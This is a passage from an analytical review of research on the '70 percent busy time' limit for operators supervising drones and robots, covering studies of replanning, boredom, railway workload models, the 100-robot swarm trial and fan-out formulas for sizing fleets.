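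An experiment needs far fewer people if everyone works at all five loads, because differences between people then cancel out. If each person's scores vary around that person's own pattern by about 7 points, seven people are enough to rule out a steady decline, and about 70 are enough to rule out the curve. A university laboratory could run such an experiment.

### Replanning every 30 seconds

Lee and colleagues wrote that the 70 percent effect had "cropped back up" in a 2010 experiment on drone scheduling. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) describe the experiment in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. One person supervised a team of uncrewed vehicles of different types that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, following a general plan that the operator had approved.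 When an automated scheduler had a better plan, a button turned green and an alert sounded, at most once every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. The operator could then compare the new plan with the old one and accept, reject or try to change it.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, concluded that rapid replanning can cause high workload and ultimately worse performance. According to Clare and colleagues, shorter intervals between prompts also raised utilization. The system therefore did worse when operators were busier, as one would expect if being too busy harms performance.

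But three prompting rates are too few to locate a break, as were the three numbers of missiles in the 2007 experiment. It's also doubtful that overload caused the worse results. Cummings and colleagues associate the poor results with operators who ignored the scheduler's prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative. This made more work for the operators and kept the vehicles from operating at full capacity. If looking at a new plan takes 15 seconds, someone who does so every 30 seconds spends half the session on it, while someone who does so every two minutes spends an eighth. If frequent changes of plan also pull vehicles away from targets they are following, busy operators will get worse results even when they are alert.

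Hart's quiet four-hour missions support this explanation. Busier operators did better at finding and destroying targets, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. Overload can't explain the worse tracking, because these operators were nowhere near it. They probably made tracking worse by interfering with automation that was working well without them.

In their own experiment, Clare and colleagues gave operators a dial for changing how often the prompts came. Each of 29 people completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could then choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. The researchers counted operators as busy while they created search tasks, identified targets, approved weapon launches, exchanged messages or compared plans.

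In sessions that started with prompts every 30 seconds, people found the fewest targets and the vehicles tracked them for the least time. People destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that started with prompts every 45 seconds. All three differences were highly significant, but busy time did not differ significantly between the sessions, and neither did the rate at which people actually looked at new plans.

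Performance therefore changed without a detectable change in average busy time. People who started with 30-second prompts may have had a hectic few minutes before they adjusted the dial, too brief to noticeably raise the average. The sessions also used different scenarios, which the researchers considered similar in difficulty, but the same result could occur if the 30-second start was always paired with a slightly harder one. Neither explanation supports a limit on average busy time.

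People who had used the simulation in an earlier experiment were somewhat busier than the others and searched somewhat more of the area, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance. A skilled operator may be busy because they know how to do more useful work.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes a related experiment in which 30 people could change the scheduler's goals. Workload and overall performance did not differ significantly between versions of the scheduler, so comparing them provides little evidence about how workload affects performance.

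### Errors that rise in a straight line

Lee and colleagues had 28 students play a simplified air traffic control game in which new aircraft kept entering the screen. The student had one chance to slow each aircraft down, speed it up or leave its speed alone, so that it wouldn't come too close to another. Choosing the wrong speed or choosing too late counted as an error. Each student played three sessions of up to 20 minutes, which alternated short breaks with spells of continuous work.

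The researchers divided the work into 15-second units. For each unit they calculated a running busy time, the share of time the student had spent working since the start of the latest break. With a 30-second break, it was 33 percent after 15 seconds of work, 70 percent after 70 seconds and 89 percent after four minutes. Using four break lengths, they obtained 33 levels of running busy time.

They then fitted a straight line to the probability of an error. If $U$ is the running busy time as a fraction, the line is

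$$P(\text{error}) = 0.235 + 0.136\,U$$

| Running busy time | Predicted share of decisions that are errors |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28.0% |
| 70% | 33.0% |
| 90% | 35.7% |

Errors rise by about 1.4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in busy time, both below and above 70 percent. This rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the reported statistics, the true increase in errors from 33 to 90 percent busy time is probably between 4 and 12 percentage points.

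Lee and colleagues took this as evidence of a linear relationship, but they did not report comparing the straight line with a bent one. With their mix of busy times, a sudden jump in the error rate from 30 to 35 percent at 70 percent busy time would have produced almost the same line. A jump of more than about 8 percentage points would probably have produced a steeper line than the one they found. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a collapse at 70 percent of running busy time, but it can't exclude a small break. Fewer than a quarter of the work units fall below 70 percent, which also leaves less data for detecting a break there.

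Running busy time is also an odd measure to compare with the 70 percent limit, because every student was busy about 90 percent of the time over each full cycle of work and break. A running figure of 70 percent rather than 90 meant that the student had returned from a break more recently, not that the student had more idle time. No student worked a whole session at 60 or 70 percent, so the experiment can't show whether people do better over 20 minutes at 65 percent than at 75.

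Running busy time rises with time since the last break, so the fitted line can't show which of the two causes the errors. Students may make more mistakes as they tire or lose concentration, and a break may help them recover. The number of aircraft on the screen may also matter, since the old ones kept flying during breaks but no new ones appeared.

The results for different break lengths weakly suggest that errors depend more on time since the last break than on busy time. Running busy time, averaged over the work units, was 82 percent in the pattern with the shortest breaks and 75 percent in the pattern with the longest. The fitted line therefore predicts slightly more errors with the shortest breaks (34.7 percent against 33.7), but the students made slightly fewer (32.8 percent against 34.0). The pattern with the shortest breaks also had the shortest spells of work, which could explain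 the lower error rate. However, the differences between patterns were far from significant (p = 0.853), and the predicted difference is only one point.

The same data could provide a better test. In the first 15 seconds after a break, all students have worked for equally long, but the running figure is twice as high after the shortest break as after the longest. If busy time matters in itself, students should make more errors then if the break was short. Lee and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

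The researchers checked whether the effects built up over a session and found no sign that they did. Errors were not significantly related to how late in a session the work came, or to which pattern of break and work came before it. This is useful for scheduling short breaks, but a 20-minute game provides little evidence about the third hour of a shift.

The students got about a third of their decisions wrong, which would be unacceptable in real air traffic control. Trained operators start with a much lower error rate, which may rise more slowly as workload increases or stay low until the work becomes very heavy.

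### Adding vehicles without adding busy time

In other experiments, researchers varied the number of vehicles to see where performance peaked. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall and Cummings (2008) had people send simulated vehicles into a maze to collect objects during eight-minute missions. Participants scored a point for each object and lost one for each vehicle still in the maze when time ran out. The teams had two, four, six or eight vehicles, and scores were highest with four to six.

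People gave commands about equally often with six vehicles as with eight, except at the start and the end, so a limit on busy time does not seem to explain this result. With eight, they sent more vehicles into the maze in the first minute, and in the last minute they rushed to reroute the ones they had sent in too late. Crandall and Cummings blame poor judgment about how many tasks there was still time for. The last-minute rush was therefore a result of earlier mistakes, but an analyst who saw only high busy time and a low score could easily mistake the busyness for the cause of the low score.

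Performance could also level off instead of falling. Crandall and Cummings point out that an operator who could handle six vehicles was free to leave the other two outside the maze, and some people did. A designer could get much the same effect by having the software limit how many vehicles are in the maze at once.

Command counts are only a rough guide to busy time, because a command can take two seconds or twenty. Donmez and colleagues measured busy time itself and found longer waits when it was high, but this doesn't show whether waits jump at some level or lengthen smoothly.

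A 2009 study by Cummings and Nehme found instead that performance was best in a middle range of busy time and fell off towards both ends, according to *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014). Cummings and Nehme calculated busy time from keystrokes and did not count monitoring. The finding supports keeping operators from getting too busy. But performance changes very little near the top of a hump-shaped curve, so a limit of 60 percent may work just as well as one of 70.

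Sibley and colleagues also warn that most experiments on supervisory control use an unrealistically fast pace, with people completing six or seven tasks a minute. At that pace, an operator who is busy 70 percent of the time spends 6 or 7 seconds on each task. A real drone operator may go a long time without a task and then face one that takes several minutes. Both operators could be busy for 70 percent of an hour, but the laboratory result may not apply to the real job.

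### Choosing when automation should take over

Adaptive automation takes over some of an operator's tasks when the load gets too high and hands them back later, so its designers have to decide what load is too high. If people generally faltered at 70 percent busy time, designers could set the system to take over tasks just below that level for every job.

Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, found that the choice is less simple. The dissertation used a computer model of an operator who monitors information from several uncrewed vehicles for threats and changes in the surroundings. The model's predicted workload agreed closely with people's own ratings, and Rusnock then used the model to test different switching rules.

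In the model, the right workload level for switching to automation depended on the task and the designer's goal. Switching early relieves the operator, but the operator may then lose track of what is happening. Handing the work back after a fixed time was better for reducing workload, while waiting until workload fell below a set level was better for situation awareness.

Rusnock's scale measures mental demand, so none of its levels corresponds to 70 percent busy time. The work is also mostly evidence about a model, although the model agreed well with human ratings. It is still some evidence against a universal limit, because designers who must weigh workload against awareness will choose different limits for different jobs.

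Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a self-driving car or a drone and report which nearby vehicles were closing in on it. Danger could come from 8 positions around the car and from 14 around the drone, including above and below. People reported a heavier workload and poorer awareness with the drone, even though busy time was the same.

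People only had to watch and report with either vehicle, so their busy time was about the same whether or not watching counts as busy, and it can't explain the difference. When the researchers added a vest that vibrated on the side the danger was coming from, awareness improved without any increase in reported workload. So operators with the same busy time may cope well or badly depending on where they have to look and what information the equipment gives them. The experiment can't show where a break would lie, because it measured workload only by questionnaire.

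### One commander and a hundred robots

The military trials in which one person supervised 100 robots seem to be the most direct challenge to any limit. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. In November 2021, two commanders took turns running a mixed group of small ground robots and drones at a US Army training site built to resemble a town. They had to gather information about the town, find a valuable target and secure it, while simulated enemies and explosives put robots out of action.

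The commander wore a virtual reality headset and rarely dealt with robots one at a time. A typical command was to survey a building, and software could then choose and send suitable robots. Each robot planned its own route. The commander could also launch whole phases of a plan the team had written in advance. On one day, the opening phase consisted of eight such commands, each sending out several robots.

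This explains how one person could supervise so many robots. Ten robots that share one command may take no more of the commander's time than one robot does, so the number of robots is a poor measure of how busy the commander was.

Adams and colleagues did not measure busy time. They estimated workload every five seconds, on a scale from 0 to 100, from five components:

- The *cognitive* part came from heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, and changes in background noise.
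- The *physical* part came from heart rate, breathing and posture.
- The *speech* part came from how fast, how loudly and at what pitch the commander spoke.
- The *auditory* part came from changes in background noise.
- The *visual* part was a fixed average from an earlier model, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker.

The researchers called any workload estimate of 60 or more "overload". This threshold came from earlier modelling and from a laboratory task in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft. A commander who works without a pause may score 45, and one who is waiting nervously for robots to return may score 60, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that the commander was busy 60 percent of the time.

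Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were over the line, or 3.1 percent. At five seconds each, that is about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Eight of the twelve shifts for which there are data had at least one such moment. The most came on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team tried to keep as many robots as possible moving:

| Part of the shift on 16 November | Average estimate | Share of estimates over the line |
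|---|---|---|
| First 35 minutes, with visitors | 54.9 | 16.2% |
| Remaining time, mostly without visitors | 48.9 | 4.7% |

During those 35 minutes, the commander sent out 74 different robots, many of them more than once. Workload rose when the commander composed new commands or tried to work out which robots were blocked and which were out of action. The longest unbroken period over the line lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, after the visitors had left. Oregon State University (2024) quotes Adams as saying that the commanders crossed the line frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

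The number of robots did not always cause the overload. The next day, strong winds and a failing radio network kept the robots on the ground for much of the shift. The commander still exceeded the overload threshold while repairing a display fault, when only two drones had tasks.

The estimates themselves are questionable. The noise meter kept failing. In the five shifts where it worked at all, only 22 percent of its readings were usable, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values similar to the good ones. On the day of the visit, the estimate of physical workload reached overload levels although the commander was not active enough to justify it, which Adams and colleagues attribute to stress and fatigue.

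The commander's ratings barely support the index either. The commander rated each kind of workload 13 times during that shift. The correlation between these ratings and the index was −0.57, so the commander tended to report a higher workload when the index was lower. At the start of the longest period of supposed overload, the index was 61 and the commander's rating was 39. Near the end of the shift, the index had fallen to 45 and the rating had risen to 53. The commander may have misjudged the load or been getting tired, but a designer could hardly use this index to decide when a person has too much to do.

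Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions despite moments of overload. They did not score performance minute by minute, so nobody can check whether the commanders made more mistakes when the index was high. Many robots went out of action, but the organizers had designed the scenario to be hard on them, so the losses do not necessarily mean that the commanders did badly.

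The commanders had also helped develop the system, and each used it for three to eight hours a week. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety problems and handled the robots on the ground. The trial is good evidence that an expert with this kind of support can direct 100 robots through a mission. It provides no evidence for or against a break at 70 percent, because the commanders might have been busy for half each shift or nearly all of it.

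## Is there also a lower limit?

There is no good evidence that performance drops sharply when busy time falls below 30 percent, although boredom is a problem in long drone missions. Several railway studies treat 30 to 70 percent as the best range, because people with too little to do get bored and stop paying attention. But in the main experiment on quiet missions, everyone was busy less than 20 percent of the time, and some did very well.

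### The inverted-U curve

The idea of a lower limit comes from the inverted-U curve, also called the Yerkes–Dodson law, on which performance is best at a moderate load and worse when the load is lower or higher. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908), the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one, giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. The mice learned fastest with moderate shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the difference was obvious, they learned faster with stronger shocks.

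Psychologists later treated the shock as a stand-in for arousal, meaning how alert or agitated an animal or person is. Other researchers then replaced arousal with workload, as Hart explains. Both steps are questionable. Operators may be calm when busy and tense about missing something when idle. The mouse results also don't support expecting one best level for every job, since the best shock depended on how hard the task was.

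Critics cited by Hart say that the curve is unclear, predicts little, and treats arousal as a single thing when it may be several. The lack of predictions matters most to a designer. If an operator's performance changes after getting a fifth drone, the curve can explain an improvement as the end of underload and a decline as the start of overload, so it fits either result unless someone says in advance where the peak is. Hart also points out that researchers had reported steep drops in performance only at high workload.

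### Four quiet hours

Hart tested the low end of the curve with missions that required almost no work. Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three in a mock control room, where each person ran a separate mission with four vehicles. Software failures spoiled the data for nine participants, which left 19 men and 11 women aged 19 to 32.

The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. People had only four targets to find in four hours, and the software released a new one each hour so that nobody could finish early. They could use the internet, read, eat and talk to each other. They earned $125 each, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

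Hart created three levels of taskload by prompting people to review the vehicles' schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The required work turned out to be much lighter than planned:

| Time between prompts | Planned busy time | Busy time on required tasks | Required work in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 2.41% | 5.8 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 1.69% | 4.1 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 1.58% | 3.8 minutes |

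People spent the rest of their busy time, which averaged 11.4 percent of the mission, on work they started themselves. They asked for a new schedule about 190 times without a prompt, or once every 76 seconds, and created about 180 search tasks that nobody had requested.

Total busy time did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.935). Hart concluded that operators drift towards a common level of busy time whatever the job requires. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the lightest and heaviest versions differed by only two minutes of required work in four hours. With about ten people per group, an experiment would detect such a small difference less than one time in ten. Individuals also varied a lot, from 5 to 18 percent busy. The experiment does provide solid evidence that people with very little to do make a good deal of extra work for themselves.

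Hart's statistical models show how much being busier helped with finding and destroying targets, and how much it harmed tracking:

| Result | Average | Predicted change if busy time is 5 percentage points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets (0 is best, 4 is worst) | 0.43 | 0.21 better |
| Destroying hostile targets (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 0.88 | 0.45 better |
| Share of time that vehicles tracked the targets they had found | 97% | 3.2 points worse |

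The inverted-U curve predicts the improvement in finding and destroying targets, since people at the low end should do better with more to do. But busier people may have done better because they ordered more searches, not because the activity kept them alert. The curve doesn't predict the worse tracking, which probably came from interfering with the automation. Busier people also answered questions about the mission less accurately (a correlation of −0.50), although they were far from overloaded.

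Hart reports in the results chapter that the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the low end of the inverted-U curve, because the three groups ended up equally busy. Hart nevertheless concludes that the curve does not hold at low workload in this kind of job, which goes further than the results support.

Hart also compared these missions with an earlier ten-minute experiment in which people were busy 30 to 70 percent of the time. The quiet missions produced both the best and the worst scores. Over a third of people in them destroyed every hostile target, which nobody had managed in the earlier experiment, but five people destroyed none. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the quiet missions had two hostile targets in four hours and the earlier experiment had five in ten minutes. Still, the results show that people can do the job well when busy far less than 30 percent of the time,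 though they might have done even better with more to do.

### Work that operators give themselves

People in Hart's experiment spent about five-sixths of their busy time on work they had chosen to do. This matters for the upper limit too, because an operator who is busy 70 percent of the time may be spending some of that time on optional work.

Suppose an operator spends 50 percent of the time on required tasks and 20 percent on optional ones, such as checking for a better route. If the designer adds a drone that brings another 10 percent of required work, and the operator drops half of the optional work to make room, logged busy time stays at 70 percent even though required work has increased. If the designer instead removes a drone, the operator may do more optional checks, so logged busy time may not fall.

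A cap on total busy time would therefore treat this operator the same as one whose required work alone takes up 70 percent of the time and who has no slack. It would make more sense to cap required work and record optional work separately. The optional work isn't necessarily wasted, since people in Hart's missions who asked for more new schedules tended to destroy hostile targets sooner.

Hart's proportions do not apply to a busy mission, because an operator whose required work fills 50 percent of the time has no time to add five times as much optional work. The experiments behind the 70 percent figure would need to report required and optional work separately to show how much of that work operators could have avoided.

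### The 30 to 70 percent band

Much of the later advice comes from research on railways. Nneji, Cummings and Stimpson (2019), in *Predicting Locomotive Crew Performance in Rail Operations with Human and Automation Assistance*, built a computer model of the workload of a locomotive engineer, the person who drives a freight train. For each ten minutes of a five-hour shift, the model calculates the engineer's busy time $U$ and converts it into a penalty that stands for worse performance:

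$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 1 - 3.33\,U & \text{if } U < 0.30 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.30 \le U \le 0.70 \\ 3.33\,U - 2.33 & \text{if } U > 0.70 \end{cases}$$

An engineer with nothing to do for ten minutes gets a penalty of 1, the same as an engineer with no free time.

The researchers used the model to test whether a conductor or automation would help the engineer. In heavy traffic, both reduced the penalty for high load. On a typical day, the average penalty for low load rose from 10.25 for an engineer working alone to 11.09 for one with both a conductor and automation. The researchers concluded that automation could harm an engineer's performance on typical days.

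This conclusion was built into the formula. If help cuts an engineer's busy time from 25 to 15 percent, the penalty rises from 0.17 to 0.50, whether or not the engineer drives worse. The researchers checked the model's busy times against observations and expert opinion, but not the penalties against real mistakes. The formula also penalizes boredom on a typical day more than three times as heavily as overload on a day with 3.5 times as many tasks (10.8 against 3.0), which is hard to believe. Nneji and colleagues do warn that the model needs to be calibrated for each use and validated further before anyone relies on its predictions.

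They say that the 30 and 70 percent thresholds rest on "results from previous experiments", and cite four works:

- Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 paper is about mice and electric shocks, and has no measure of busy time.
- Rouse's 1980 book is one of the usual sources for 70 percent, and the basis for its figure is unclear.
- *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016) is a review that organizes earlier research on boredom and identifies gaps in it. It could at best point to an experiment that found a drop at 30 percent.
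- *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013) is a journal article about the quiet four-hour missions. Since nobody in them was busy more than 18 percent of the time, they can't show what happens at 30.

Nneji and colleagues also cite Donmez and colleagues to justify penalizing low and high load equally. Donmez and colleagues found longer waits at high utilization, which supports a penalty above 70 percent but not one below 30 percent.

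Later work applied the band to other jobs. In the dissertation *A Workload Model for Designing & Staffing Future Transportation Network Operations*, Nneji (2019) modelled the work of railway and airline dispatchers, who manage trains or flights from a control centre. Nneji also considered the people who might one day oversee fleets of air taxis. The dissertation states that performance declines above 70 percent, but is more cautious about the lower limit, saying only that "some suggest" a similar result below 30.

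*A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance* (Nneji and Cummings, 2024), a report on train dispatchers for the US Federal Railroad Administration, states without the earlier caution that performance is more likely to suffer below 30 percent and above 70 percent busy time. It cites much the same sources as the dissertation.

Both works also cite a more relevant source than the research on mice, a 2010 chapter by Cummings and Nehme. It probably describes the same finding as their 2009 study, in which performance was best in a middle range of busy time. This finding is the best evidence that performance declines at low load, but it gives no particular reason to set the lower limit at 30 percent instead of 20 or 40.

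The lower limit also depends on what counts as work. In the locomotive model, watching the displays in the cab counts as work and takes up 22 percent of the engineer's working time, but Hart did not count watching. If attentive watching counts, the busy time of the people in the quiet missions rises from far below the band to just inside it.

The length of the averaging period also matters. In the typical shift that Nneji and colleagues describe, a lone engineer is busy 37 percent of the time on average, which is within the band of 30 to 70 percent. But when measured over ten-minute periods, the engineer's busy time is below 30 percent for 80 minutes of the shift and above 70 percent for 20 minutes. The dispatcher model uses one-hour periods, which would average out many of these swings.

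### Does boredom harm performance?

There is better evidence that people lose concentration during long, quiet work. Hart describes two studies of simulated air traffic control in which people took longer to notice conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, as a two-hour session went on. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, mentions a 2005 study by Gunn and colleagues that found that vigilance declined during a drone task.

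Real drone crews do get bored. MIT News describes shifts of up to 12 hours that operators spend mostly watching and waiting. Hart cites a study of Predator drone crews in which 92 percent of pilots reported moderate to total boredom.

Researchers disagree about why concentration fades. According to Wohleber, Hancock blames the dull displays in typical laboratory experiments, which bore people and leave them with little sense of control. If so, a better display could keep people alert without making them any busier. Warm and colleagues think automation itself is the problem, because it turns active operators into monitors however good the display is. If they are right, operators may need more active work, but their theory doesn't specify how much.

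Another common argument is that air traffic controllers make a large share of their planning and attention errors when traffic is simple. This doesn't show that quiet periods are more dangerous, because controllers may spend most of their time in them. If 70 percent of working hours were quiet and half of all errors happened then, the hourly error rate would be less than half as high in quiet periods as in busy ones.

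Hart's own participants did lose focus. The share of time they spent fully attending to the display fell by 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by another 7 in the third, then levelled off. But their reactions to events generally got faster over the four hours, according to the journal article. They may have been learning the task quickly enough to make up for their lost focus.

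Distraction didn't always lead to poor results either. The winner gave the mission full attention 75 percent of the time. The person in second place scored almost as well despite spending much of the session in a political debate. The debate lasted about two hours, and he turned back to the mission about 42 times an hour during it.

His success inspired an experiment with alerts. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), nine students each ran two four-hour missions, one with chimes that reminded them to look at the display. The rate of the chimes rose and fell in a regular cycle to encourage the students to switch their attention back and forth.

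The chimes did not significantly change people's performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some people found them confusing because they were already watching the display. The chimes did seem to affect the most distracted person, whose attention rose and fell with them. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his score was lower with chimes than without, perhaps because he had less practice in that session, which was his first. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

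Its most useful result for the lower limit is that people were distracted only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Hart's experiment. Required tasks took up 2.1 percent of their time, about the same as in Hart's experiment, and they were busy 14.6 percent of the time in total. Low busy time alone therefore can't explain the distraction that Hart saw.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues point out that their participants were less prone to boredom than the average American, according to a standard questionnaire. Higher pay per session and a camera pointed at each participant may also have helped. But the questionnaire didn't predict who would do well, and the best and worst performers had the same score.

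## How is the limit turned into a number of drones?

The number of drones one person can supervise is calculated by dividing the share of time an operator may be busy by the share each drone takes up. With a 70 percent limit and drones that each take 10 percent of the operator's time, one person can supervise seven. However, a drone's share is hard to determine, and an operator can stay under the limit while drones wait dangerously long for help.

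### Dividing up the operator's time

Two durations describe how much attention a drone needs. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator spends on the drone to bring it back to acceptable performance. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long the drone can then fly alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. In each cycle of length $NT + IT$, the drone occupies the operator for $IT$, so its share of the operator's time is

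$$u = \frac{IT}{NT + IT}$$

At that rate, $1/u$ drones would fill the operator's time completely. This is fan-out in its simplest form:

$$FO = \frac{1}{u} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Engineers devised the formula for ground robots, and Cummings and Mitchell regard it as an ideal upper bound, because it assumes that no vehicle ever waits. A 70 percent cap lowers the number to $0.7/u$. If the operator also spends a share $m$ of the time on messages and reports, that share comes off the cap first:

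$$N = \frac{0.7 - m}{u}$$

Suppose each drone needs 30 seconds of help and can then fly alone for 270 seconds. Each drone then takes 30/300, or 10 percent, of the operator's time, which gives a fan-out of 10 drones without the limit and 7 with the 70 percent limit. If messages and reports take 20 percent of the operator's time, only 50 percent is left for drones, and the number falls to 5.

| Help needed | Time alone | Share per drone | Fan-out | With a 70% cap | With a 70% cap and 20% messages |
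|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 270 seconds | 10% | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 270 seconds | 18% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 135 seconds | 18% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 570 seconds | 5% | 20 | 14 | 10 |

(The last three columns are rounded down to whole drones.)

Doubling the interaction time cuts the capped number of drones from 7 to 3, and halving the neglect time does the same, because only the ratio of the two times matters. Changing the cap has much less effect. In the first row, a cap of 60 percent allows 6 drones and a cap of 80 percent allows 8. A planner who is unsure whether an interaction takes 30 or 60 seconds should probably find out before reconsidering the 70 percent cap.

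For a mixed fleet, the planner adds up the share of the operator's time that each task takes. Two inspection drones at 15 percent each and messages at 20 percent take 50 percent in total. That leaves 20 percent under the 70 percent limit, enough for five delivery drones at 4 percent each.

Because waiting drones make no new requests, the formula slightly overstates how busy the operator will be. In the fixed-fleet model, if the drones in the first row need help at random times, the operator is busy 64 percent of the time with seven drones and 71 percent with eight. Seven is therefore still the most the 70 percent limit allows, although a drone waits an average of 29 seconds for attention.

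### When all the drones need help at once

The conversion treats requests as spread over the mission. But suppose a radio link fails and all seven drones need 30 seconds of help at the same moment. The operator works for three and a half minutes without a break, and the last drone waits three minutes for help. This adds less than 6 percentage points to the operator's busy time averaged over an hour.

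If no drone can safely wait longer than $D$, the fleet can have at most

$$N = 1 + \frac{D}{IT}$$

drones. With 30 seconds of help per drone and a longest safe wait of 60 seconds, that is three drones instead of seven. If each drone needs 60 seconds of help, it is two. Neglect time doesn't appear in this formula at all. Drones that need help only once a week would take up almost none of the operator's time, and a 70 percent cap would allow thousands of them, but three would still be the limit if they all failed together.

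Designers can raise this limit without making the operator less busy on an average day. If drones automatically circle or land when they lose their link, they can safely wait longer for the operator. If one command can send the whole fleet home, the operator no longer has to deal with the drones one by one.

A shared deadline can cause the same kind of rush, as it did in the maze missions when people sent in too many of their eight robots. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, found that only three of 16 people deliberately used fewer robots than they had. Averaging these operators' work over the eight-minute mission would hide the minute in which they lost robots.

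### Adding the time that drones wait

Cummings and Mitchell proposed a version of fan-out that includes waiting. They add the average wait, $WT$, to the interaction time:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

The wait is the time a drone spends in line while the operator deals with another one, plus the time it needs help without the operator noticing. In the example with 30 seconds of help and 270 seconds alone, an average wait of 15 seconds lowers fan-out from 10 to 7, and a wait of 30 seconds lowers it to 5.5. For these drones, a 70 percent cap therefore has the same effect as assuming an average wait of 15 seconds.

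A planner should therefore also be careful about applying both corrections. Multiplying the 5.5 by 0.7 gives 3.85, which allows only three drones. That makes sense if the cap is meant to keep the operator alert, but if it is meant to prevent long waits, the planner has counted the waits twice.

### Four strike drones and four kinds of help

Cummings and Mitchell estimated the effect of waiting from their simulation of four strike drones. They built four versions of the display that helped operators manage the schedule:

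| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets, deadlines and the next expected action in a text table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods to the timeline and recommended schedule changes |
| Superactive | Added automatic arming and firing to the timeline, with 30 seconds for the operator to veto each action |

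Each version had only three users. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice mission with no more than two mistakes in replanning or targeting. Everyone then completed two half-hour sessions, one easier and one harder. The simulation ran several times faster than real time so that a strike lasting hours would fit into a session.

People solved each drone's problem faster with the active and superactive versions than with the other two. By the simple formula, they should therefore have been able to handle more drones with more automation. But when Cummings and Mitchell added the waits from the harder sessions, the predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version. Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed a problem.

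Even the superactive version lost 36 percent. It armed and fired by itself, so operators could not forget to, but they still had to notice when a drone needed a new route. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that users of the active version, who fixated on the schedule, were not effectively controlling their four drones.

A 70 percent cap reduces simple fan-out by 30 percent, whatever the display. The waits reduced it by more than 30 percent with all four displays, and by more than 60 percent with the worst one. If these estimates are right, a planner who relied on the cap would have assigned operators too many drones with every display.

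However, the estimates are rough. Cummings and Mitchell gave every participant four drones and calculated capacity from the measured waits. They did not test whether people coped with fewer drones and failed with more. The formula also counts each minute a drone waits as a minute of the operator's time, although two drones can wait during the same minute. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction, and warn against generalizing from it to other kinds of work.

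The cap has a worse problem with unnoticed drones, because it can allow more drones for an operator who misses them. Suppose a planner watches an operator at work and divides the time spent on each drone by the length of the drone's whole cycle. If the operator notices every problem at once, the drone in the example takes 30 seconds out of 300, or 10 percent, and the cap allows 7 drones. If the operator overlooks each problem for 264 seconds, the average unnoticed wait in the experiment, the drone takes 30 seconds out of 564, or 5.3 percent, and the cap allows 13.

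To avoid this, planners need to measure how long drones wait as well as how long operators work. They can also consider the consequences of a wait. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007), a book chapter, combines time measurements with a model that relates the operator's performance to mission costs and complexity. With such a model, a planner could accept long waits for a drone carrying a parcel but not for one flying towards a defended target.

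### A drone's share changes with the size of the fleet

The conversion also assumes that a drone needs the same amount of attention in a small fleet as in a large one. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this in a separate experiment where 12 people did the same maze task with two to eight robots. The best team size was again four to six. The researchers then checked whether several fan-out methods could have predicted the best team size from sessions with only one team size.

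The simple fan-out estimate of how many robots a person could handle rose with the number of robots they had during the measurements. It fell in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight robots, and a planner who had already tested teams that large would have little need for a prediction.

Neglect time changed drastically between the smallest and largest teams, but interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds, too little to be the cause. People with two robots had spare time and used it to adjust routes, which ended many periods of neglect early. People with eight robots left each one alone until it reached its goal. They also sent robots deeper into the maze, so the trips took longer.

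A drone company that runs a trial with only two drones can therefore greatly overestimate how much of the operator's time each drone needs. Suppose the operator, out of habit, leaves each drone alone for 70 seconds and then spends 30 seconds on it. Each drone takes 30 percent of the operator's time, so a 70 percent cap allows only two. With seven drones, the same operator might leave each one alone for the full 270 seconds, which would reduce each drone's share to 10 percent and keep the total within the cap.

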